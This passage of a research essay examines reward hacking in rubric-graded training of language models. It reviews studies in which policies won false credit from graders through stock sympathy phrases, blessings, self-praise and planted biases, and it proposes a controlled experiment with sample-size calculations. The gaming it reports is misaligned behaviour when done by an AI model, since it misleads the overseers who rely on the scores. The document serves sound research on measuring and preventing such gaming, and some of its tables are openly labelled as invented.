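The same study tests rubric dropout, which randomly drops criteria during training. The table gives the results at step 600. The first three columns of figures are for ordinary training, and the last is for training that dropped about half of the criteria. The shares of false credits are calculated from the reported counts.

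| Model and test | Credited | Falsely credited | Share of credits that were false | The same share with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 87.7% | 41.5% | 47% | 44% |
| 8B, science | 89.5% | 43.4% | 48% | 39% |
| 4B, medicine | 87.7% | 46.9% | 53% | 49% |
| 4B, science | 92.2% | 54.1% | 59% | 58% |

After ordinary training, about half of the credits the training grader gave were false according to the stronger judge. The training grader made the opposite mistake, denying credit that the stronger judge would have given, on at most 3.1% of criteria.

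The policy had never trained on these criteria, which physicians had written for other prompts, but what it learned from the training rubrics still earned it false credit on them. This suggests that it learned general writing habits rather than tricks for single criteria.

Yang and colleagues also report how often the 8B model's answers met each type of criterion at step 600, according to the stronger judge.

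| Type of criterion | Ordinary training | Half of the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical content (medicine) | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| Context awareness (medicine, part of clinical content) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Communication (medicine) | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Comparisons (science) | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Examples (science) | 59.5% | 63.4% |
| Citations (science) | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The low figure for communication does not by itself show that models game value criteria more often, because the results don't show that the training grader credited communication and clinical criteria equally often. If it credited 87.7% of each, its average over all types, about 60% of the communication credits and 43% of the clinical ones would be false. If it credited 60% of communication criteria and 90% of clinical criteria, the false shares would be 41% and 44%.

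The problem is clearest for citation criteria, which the answers almost never met. If the grader credited only one in ten of them, about 95% of those credits would be undeserved, and citation criteria, which don't concern values, would have the highest gaming rate in the study. If the grader credited none, the model gained nothing from them.

Comparing how often the model games each type of criterion requires the training grader's credit rates for those types as well as the pass rates. The pass rates also come from a single checkpoint, so they don't show which types of criteria the model used to meet and later stopped meeting.

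Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works by protecting criteria that take real effort, since the largest gains were on context awareness and analytical science questions. The explanation is plausible, but the jump in context awareness from 31.3% to 44.0% didn't recur in the 4B model, whose score rose only from 34.0% to 34.5%.

### Credit that survives deletion

*MetaRubric* tests for false credit more directly by removing what a criterion requires and checking whether the grader still gives credit. In 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, GPT-5.5 deleted the required information or action and left general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%.

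As a control, GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content. The two graders then upheld 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits they had given. Deleting the required content therefore removed only 11 more percentage points of credit than deleting general statements did when GPT-4o-mini graded, and 25 more when GPT-5.4-mini graded.

Some of the original answers may never have contained the required content, in which case there was nothing to delete and the grader repeated its earlier mistake. The 82.0% would then include false credits from before the edit as well as new ones. Both are grading errors, but only the new ones show that the grader missed a deletion.

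In one of the study's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions but doesn't include that question, and the grader gives credit anyway. The requirement contains no value word, and a reader could check it by looking for the question in the answer.

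A carelessly worded rubric can let bad answers pass, just as a careless grader can. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric that asks for the capital of France and gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. Another criterion asks for a definition of convergence without stating the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. In their method, one model writes bad answers that satisfy a rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them.

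In both examples, adding the missing fact repairs the rubric. The earlier list of checks for empathy also grew after each cold reply, but it was unclear what a complete list would contain. Supporting the special-resistance reading requires evidence comparing how far each kind of criterion can be repaired, which the existing counts of false credit don't provide.

### Planting a bias in the grader

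In ordinary training, researchers have to infer what misled the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by introducing a known flaw in the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. They recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to exploit the bonus.

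They tried four features on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. The table shows the training step at which the model had clearly begun to exploit each feature.

| Feature that earned the bonus | HealthBench | VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | 68 | Not during the run |
| Particular words | 91 | 116 |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 | 478 |
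| A particular layout | Not during the run | 301 |

A grader biased toward blessing phrases resembles one that accepts stock sympathy. On HealthBench, the model exploited this bias sooner than any other and never learned to exploit the grader's bias toward layout, as we would expect if models gamed value criteria more. On VerInstruct, however, the model learned to exploit the layout bias and never the bias toward blessing phrases.

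Wang and colleagues suspect that the model missed some features because they are rare in that kind of answer. They also measured how strongly each exploited feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio that is 1 when a feature is equally common in good and bad answers and below 1 when it is more common in bad ones. On HealthBench, the ratio was 1.02 for blessings, 0.91 for the particular words and 0.57 for self-praise. In both settings, the model took longer to exploit features with lower ratios. Training on the honest part of the score discourages a habit that is more common in bad answers, so the model has fewer chances to learn that the habit raises its score.

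After that, it mattered how easily the model could write each feature. When the researchers asked for each feature directly, the model produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout then spread through the model's answers much more slowly than the other features, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

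These results fit the generic Goodhart reading fairly well. How soon the model exploited a fault depended on its earlier habits and on how easy the feature was to write, while the feature's connection with warmth had no consistent effect. However, six successful runs with one small model are a narrow basis for a general rule. Because the experiment gave every feature the same bonus, it can show what a model does once a grader has a fault, but not whether real graders have more faults when they judge empathy.

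Both planted faults hurt the model's HealthBench performance compared with training without any bonus, which raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for blessings, the score rose only to 43.2, and with the bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1. Self-praise also arises without a planted bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models misled rubric graders by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

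### Training for empathy

Models trained specifically to be empathetic should provide better evidence about value criteria. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some of this training now uses rubrics to set the reward, usually with the same criteria throughout a conversation. The paper criticizes this approach because a person's needs change as they talk. Someone may want reassurance first and then practical advice, so a criterion that was right at the start can reward the wrong reply later.

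Like empathy, the right dose of paracetamol depends on context. It changes during a conversation if the mother mentions that she gave some an hour ago.

*RLVER* (2025), which trains conversational agents with rewards based on emotion, reports that models that answered without a thinking step tended to settle on safe stock phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". Models that planned before answering used more varied language and responded more to the particular situation. Both kinds of model were trained toward the same goal, so the goal alone can't explain the stock phrases.

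This tendency is hard to convert into a gaming rate because "You're not alone" may be what some people needed to hear. Someone would have to judge each reply in the context of its conversation.

*Echo-N1* (2025) reports that, in training for empathetic dialogue, a reward model that returned only a number led to severe gaming, while one that generated its judgments as text allowed stable training. Again, the goal was the same both times, which suggests that much of the problem came from the grader. But stable training doesn't prove that the replies were empathetic, because a grader that always gives high scores to the same hollow sympathy could also produce a smooth, rising reward.

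*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to continue conversations as a person would, using a model with only 3 billion parameters as the grader. This very small grader produced an exaggerated version of the problem. The trained models wrote long replies full of repeated affirmations, needless questions and excessive politeness. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had no part in the training.

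That result favors the generic reading, because tricks involving tone worked less well on a better grader. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also tested factual tricks on both graders. If those worked even less well than tone tricks on the stronger model, value criteria could still be harder to protect.

Other studies have examined how training for warmth affects accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) attributes a loss of reliability to warmth. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the earlier work lacked by fine-tuning models on about 15,900 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites.

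Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either the original or the warm replies. Its score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies but was 0.41 with the warm ones. Much of the decline seems to have come from the conversations themselves rather than their tone.

The warm version raised Llama's average score on counseling questions from 3.47 to 4.28, with GPT-4o as the judge. It is less clear whether the replies became more empathetic or only sounded warmer. Shi and colleagues warn that existing measures of empathy often rely on "shallow warmth proxies", and a grader with that weakness would give higher scores in either case. These models learned from examples rather than from a grader's reward, so the increase doesn't count as gaming under the proposed measurement. The control is still useful for rubric experiments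 because a model trained on value criteria can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to values.

### How much false credit fell on factual criteria

Along with examples, a rough calculation from Mahmoud and colleagues' figures supports the claim that models game factual criteria heavily. Criteria about factual content, including topics, lists and specific assertions, carried 70.6% of the weight in their medical rubrics. By the end of the run with the weak grader, 65% of new credits were false.

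Suppose new credits were spread over the categories in proportion to their weight. Even if every new credit outside the factual categories were false, those credits would account for only 29.4 of the 65 points. The other 35.6 points would have to come from factual criteria, so at least half of the new factual credits (35.6/70.6) would be false. The true distribution may differ, but it would have to be very uneven for the factual rate to be low.

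By the same calculation, the overall rate of 65% is compatible with any gaming rate on style and communication criteria, from zero to 100%. These criteria carried 11.3% of the weight. If none of the new credits on them were false, the rate for everything else would be 73%, and if all of them were false, it would be 61%. A separate rate for empathy or respect would be even harder to recover, because style isn't the same as value.

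Chance also affects these results more than one would guess from the neat curves. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. So did Yang and colleagues, except that they trained the 4B medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. Late in training, the average score from the stronger judge was 26.2 in one of those runs and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for ordinary training. The apparent benefit of dropping criteria in that setting was therefore about as large as the difference between two runs of the same method. A difference of a few points between value and factual criteria could easily come from chance too.

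The trained models had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, which may have less need to evade questions of fact. In both main studies, language models judged which credits were wrongly given, and they may share the training grader's tendency to give credit for polite phrases.

Some of the missing numbers could be calculated from existing data. In Yang and colleagues' medical test, both judges graded every positively weighted criterion at step 600, and each criterion has a HealthBench tag. False credits could therefore be counted by tag without new training or grading. This would allow a comparison between clinical content and communication, but raters would still have to identify the value criteria by hand.

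## A design that could separate the two explanations

The published experiments show that models game rubrics, but none compares value criteria with equally vague criteria that contain no value word. The protocol proposed below would make that comparison, and it combines the controls for leniency, weight and wording discussed above.

1. Write criteria for all four combinations of evaluative or descriptive and vague or precise, each in a whole and a decomposed version.
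2. Train some copies of a model on the whole versions and others on the decomposed versions, and keep one copy untrained.
3. Have experts judge replies from all of these models without knowing which model wrote which reply.
4. Calculate whether decomposition increases gaming more for value words than for equally vague descriptive words.
5. Repeat the training with more descriptive checks for each word, and see whether gaming keeps falling.

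### Writing matched criteria

For the mother whose child has a fever, the criteria might look like this.

| Kind | Whole version | Decomposed version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and vague | Shows empathy with the mother's worry | Names her fear; mentions her older son's seizure; says which changes in breathing need urgent help; does not tell her to calm down |
| Descriptive and vague | Gives a fairly detailed account of how to watch the child overnight | Says how often to check; names two things to look at; says what to write down; says when to stop checking |
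| Evaluative and fairly precise | Does not blame the mother for the fever | Does not say that she caused it; does not say what she should have done earlier; does not ask why she waited; does not compare her with other parents |
| Descriptive and fairly precise | States the dose for this child (240 mg) | Gives a number of milligrams; the number is 240; says that this is a single dose; gives no other amount for a single dose |

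The main comparison is between the two vague kinds. Splitting the dose criterion should change very little, so it serves as a control for the effect of splitting itself. The blame criterion also needs to be paired with the earlier criterion "does not recommend aspirin".

Each value criterion should have the same weight as its descriptive partner and contain the same number of requirements. Before training, the grader should give credit for each about equally often. Readers in a trial should also disagree about the two equally often, since otherwise the descriptive word isn't as vague as the value word. Researchers should record how lenient the grader is on each criterion but shouldn't match the pairs on leniency, because doing so could remove the value criteria that are hardest to grade.

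The four checks together carry the same weight as the criterion they replace, and a reply gets that weight only if it passes all four. If each check earned points separately, decomposition would also change how the points add up, which affected training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* even when the wording stayed the same. However, all-or-nothing credit can give many replies the same reward. When that study merged each medical rubric into a single unit, about two-thirds of the groups of responses received identical rewards, so the policy could learn nothing from them. Groups of four checks should cause less of this problem, and a short pilot run would show how much less.

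The people who write the checks can bias the result too. Someone who believes that no list captures empathy may not try hard to write a good one. Supporters of each explanation should write checks for both kinds of words, with the same time limit. A separate group should then remove any check that only restates the value word, such as "responds warmly" for "empathy".

### Training the models and judging their replies

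Yang and colleagues found that habits learned from one set of rubrics carry over to others, so the whole and decomposed versions need separate training runs. A policy trained on both could learn a stock phrase from "shows empathy" and use it where the rubric contains only checks. Each run should still include all four kinds of criteria, so that a run-wide change, such as longer replies, affects both value and descriptive criteria.

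Whichever version the model trained on, the experts judge whether the reply shows empathy with the mother's worry. For the decomposed version, a credit counts as gamed if the training grader passes the reply on all four checks but the experts find no empathy, as with the cold reply. For some of these cases, the experts should also judge the four checks themselves. If they find that the reply fails one, the grader made a mistake, and if they find that it passes all four, the checks leave out part of what empathy requires.

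Here, the gaming rate for each kind of criterion is the number of gamed credits divided by the total number of criteria of that kind (*F/T*), which stays fixed across runs. Training changes which criteria the model meets and which earn credit, so dividing by the number met or the number credited would compare different sets of criteria in different runs.

Keeping the experts blind will be difficult. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, replies became 1.6 to 4.1 times as long during training, so an expert could often guess which model wrote a reply. Researchers could ask the untrained model for long replies and mix those in, but leave them out when calculating its gaming rate. They could also ask the experts to guess the source of each reply after judging it. If the experts guess well, researchers should check whether the verdicts differ between replies whose source the experts recognized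 and the rest.

### Does decomposition do more harm to value words?

On the special-resistance reading, replacing "empathetic" with a list loses part of the word's meaning, and training teaches the model to exploit what is missing. Replacing "fairly detailed" with a list should lose less, because the list leaves out only how much detail is enough. On the generic Goodhart reading, both lists are imperfect measures, and using them should affect the two criteria about equally if the original words are equally vague and the checks equally good.

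The following rates are invented.

| Criteria | Version | Untrained | Trained | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative and vague | Whole | 20% | 38% | 18 |
| Evaluative and vague | Decomposed | 14% | 40% | 26 |
| Descriptive and vague | Whole | 20% | 36% | 16 |
| Descriptive and vague | Decomposed | 12% | 31% | 19 |

For value words, training adds 18 points of gaming with the whole version and 26 with the decomposed version, so decomposition adds 8 points. For descriptive words, it adds 19 − 16 = 3 points. The result of the test is the difference between these differences:

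$$(26-18)-(19-16)=8-3=5\text{ points}$$

Decomposing a vague word costs 3 points in this example whether or not the word is evaluative, and another 5 if it is.

Simpler comparisons of the same figures would exaggerate the effect. The trained models game 40% of the decomposed value criteria and 31% of the decomposed descriptive ones, a gap of 9 points. Subtracting the 2-point gap for the whole versions (38% against 36%) leaves 7 points. But 2 of those 7 points existed before training, because using checks reduced the untrained model's rate by 8 points for descriptive words and only 6 for value words.

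The precise criteria help explain such a result. If decomposing "does not blame the mother" also does more harm than decomposing the descriptive criterion paired with it, evaluative wording causes problems even when it is fairly precise. If it doesn't, the problems arise only when wording is both evaluative and vague.

This test could miss a real special resistance to gaming. If the training grader already scores "shows empathy" with a crude hidden checklist, replacing it with four real checks could even reduce gaming. A result near zero could mean either that decomposition is harmless or that the grader never applied the full meaning of "empathy". Before training, researchers can find out which is more likely by giving the grader planted replies, including some that are empathetic without any stock phrase and some that are cold but contain one.

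### Adding more checks

In the second test, rubric writers produce lists of 2, 4, 8 and 16 checks for each vague word, and researchers train models on lists of each length. If generic pressure explains the gaming, the gaming rate should fall as the checks cover more of what the word requires, until it is close to the rate for factual criteria. If value words are especially hard to break down into checks, the rate should level off above the rate for factual criteria.

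*F/T* would be misleading here because long lists are harder to pass. Suppose an empathetic reply has a 90% chance of passing each check, independently. It passes all four checks on a short list 66% of the time, but all 16 on a long one only 19% of the time. Gamed credits could become rarer simply because fewer replies earned credit. Dividing by the credited criteria (*F/C*) is better for this test because it shows how often a reply that passes the entire list still lacks the quality. Researchers should also report how many good replies each list rejects.

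Invented results might look like this, with a factual rate of 12%.

| Checks per word | Evaluative and vague | Descriptive and vague |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 46% |
| 4 | 37% | 33% |
| 8 | 31% | 22% |
| 16 | 29% | 15% |

The descriptive rate approaches 12%, while the value rate has almost stopped falling at 29%. This pattern is consistent with special resistance, but a plateau can have other causes.

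A plateau may also appear because the writers have run out of ideas. Lists for value words can grow without covering anything new, as with the nine overlapping questions about empathy. Researchers can detect this by counting how many replies each new check rejects that the earlier checks accepted. If the last eight checks reject almost nothing, the list has stopped improving, and the plateau is weak evidence about the word. A new team could then read the gamed replies and write checks against them, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues do with a language model in *Rubric Armor*. The team should then train a new policy on the revised list, because a list that catches the old tricks may still miss new ones.

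Grading mistakes can also keep the rate from falling. If experts reject deserved credits, even a perfect list looks gamed, and the training grader's errors on the checks have a similar effect. Having the experts judge the checks too would show how much of the plateau remains when every check has the right verdict. The descriptive words are another control, because the same writers, grader and experts produced their results.

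A falling rate is therefore better evidence than a plateau, because one list that brings the value rate down to the factual rate shows that a good list exists. If five teams fail to write such a list, a sixth might still succeed, though each failure by a capable team makes that less likely.

Shapelessness doesn't strictly predict a plateau either, because longer lists could keep making the failures rarer. Supporters of special resistance would therefore have to say, before the experiment, roughly where they expect the failure rate to stop falling.

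### How many criteria the comparison needs

Small differences need large samples. If two gaming rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent criteria needed of each kind is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To tell a rate of 30% from one of 35%, researchers need about 1,370 criteria of each kind. This assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm (*z* = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power, *z* = 0.84). The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4375/0.0025. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes this type of calculation for language model evaluations.

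Criteria about the same reply aren't independent, because one careless reply can fail several of them. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, cites the standard correction from survey sampling. It multiplies the sample size by

$$1+\rho(m-1)$$

where *m* is the number of criteria per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. With five criteria of one kind per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so researchers need about 1,920 criteria of each kind from some 385 prompts. Using one criterion of each kind per prompt would take fewer judgments but about 1,370 prompts.

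Ignoring the correlation can make results look far more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on a reading test with several questions per passage. The paper also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analyzing the differences between their scores, because variation in difficulty partly cancels out. For the same reason, the study should put matched value and descriptive criteria in the same prompts where possible.

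The main test needs more data than a comparison of two rates because four trained rates contribute random error. With the invented rates above, detecting a 5-point difference of differences takes about 2,900 criteria in each of the four groups, before correcting for clustering or for uncertainty in the untrained model's rates.

### Showing that two effects are equal

Supporters of the generic reading can't show that the two rates are equal by failing to find a difference. Suppose an experiment with 400 criteria of each kind finds gaming rates of 31% and 30%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true gap of 6 points. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call the belief that a non-significant result shows "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

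In an equivalence test, researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, in either direction, and test whether they can reject that assumption. At the usual 5% level, they can reject it if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With 400 criteria of each kind, the interval for the 1-point difference runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the test fails with a 5-point margin. With 1,440 of each kind, the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points and the test passes.

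The figure of 1,440 comes from a formula in Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*:

$$n=\frac{2(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin divided by the standard deviation of a single verdict. If both rates are 30%, the standard deviation is √0.21, or 0.46, so a 5-point margin gives $\Delta$ = 0.109. The two *z* values are 1.64 and 1.28 for 80% power, so the test needs about 1,440 criteria of each kind before the correction for clustering. The same test on a difference of differences needs about twice as many in each group.

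*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar formula with $z_\beta$ in place of $z_{\beta/2}$, which would give a sample size of about 1,040. But if the true difference is zero, a sample of that size has a power of only about 60%, because the result has to pass two tests. Even 1,440 is too few if the rates differ slightly. With a true difference of 2 points, researchers would need about 2,900.

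The choice of margin matters as much as the sample size. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin for its comparisons and repeated them with 3 and 7 points. In the gaming comparison, a 3-point margin would require about 4,000 criteria of each kind, and a 7-point margin about 730. There is no universal rule for setting the margin, so supporters of special resistance should state the smallest effect they would count as a success, and that number should become the margin before training begins. Such statements are rare. Singh examined 16 claims that compressed language models perform as well as the originals, and none had stated a margin in advance.

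Singh also reports 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right. Decomposition could likewise stop the gaming of 12% of criteria and start it on another 12%, leaving the overall rate unchanged, so researchers should report both percentages.

### Repeated training runs

A sample of thousands of criteria from one trained model mostly describes that model. If researchers trained it again with a different random seed, which changes the order of the data and the sampled replies, it might learn different habits.

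Suppose the gap between value and descriptive criteria varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. In one run with 1,370 criteria of each kind, sampling the criteria adds a standard error of about 1.8 points, which makes the combined standard error 5.3 points. Doubling the number of criteria reduces the combined error only to 5.2 points, while adding a second run on new prompts reduces it to 3.8.

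*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many runs are needed to detect such differences. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 100. Published experiments usually use far fewer. Mahmoud and colleagues say they trained each configuration once because of limited computing power. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three runs, and its appropriateness scores had a spread of 2.2 points for ordinary rubric training and 3.6 points for the grouped criteria.

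Studies disagree about where the variation between runs comes from. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved accuracy by up to 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training method. But *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) attributes at most 10% of the variance to the seed, and most of the rest to the sample of training data and to unexplained differences between runs. It therefore makes sense to change the seed and draw new training prompts for each run.

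The final analysis should use one number from each run, the gap between its value and descriptive criteria. Pooling the criteria from all runs as if they were independent would repeat the clustering mistake on a larger scale. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual corrections, and with 11 to 20 clusters a nominal 5% false-alarm rate rises to 8–12%. A *t* test on the per-run gaps doesn't need those corrections.

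The two sources of error also add up. Sixteen runs per version would be enough if sampling criteria added no error, and 2,900 criteria per group would be enough if all runs were identical. With both kinds of error, an experiment with those numbers has only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Raising that chance back to 80% takes about 32 runs per version, each with about 180 criteria per group. Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 H100 chips for about a day and a half per run, so the 64 runs for both versions would occupy those chips for roughly three months.

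A first experiment could instead aim to detect a 10-point effect, which would take about nine runs per version, or just under four weeks on the same chips. The gap may also vary by less than 5 points, because changes that affect both kinds of criteria cancel out. A pilot with three or four runs per version would give a rough estimate of this variation.

### What each pattern of results would support

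Researchers should publish the decision table, the margin and the main comparison before training. In the table, "equivalent" means that the 90% interval lies inside the margin. A statistically significant difference can therefore still count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10 points.

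| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Decomposition increases gaming more for value words. With longer lists from several teams, the value rate levels off above the factual rate while the descriptive rate keeps falling. | Special resistance |
| Decomposition has equivalent effects on value and descriptive words, and longer lists bring both rates close to the factual rate. | Generic Goodhart |
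| Decomposition increases gaming more for value words, but longer lists bring the value rate close to the factual rate. | Mostly generic Goodhart: value words need more checks, but checks can capture them |
| Decomposition has equivalent effects, but only the value rate levels off. | Weak support for special resistance, provided that the grader also applied the whole value word crudely |
| Decomposition has equivalent effects, and both vague rates level off above the factual rate. | Neither: vagueness, poor checks or grading errors could set the limit |
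| Decomposition increases gaming more for descriptive words. | Evidence against special resistance, unless the descriptive checks were worse |
| Training increases gaming more for value words, by the same amount in both versions. | Neither by itself: the grader may make larger errors on value words for several reasons |
| Value criteria have a higher rate, but the gap was just as large before training. | Neither: the grader was more lenient about value words from the start |
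| Decomposition does detectably more harm to value words, but the difference is inside the margin. | A real effect that is too small to support special resistance |
| The main test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. | Neither: the experiment needs more runs |
| Training produces hardly any gaming of any kind. | Neither: the training was too short or the grader too accurate to test them |
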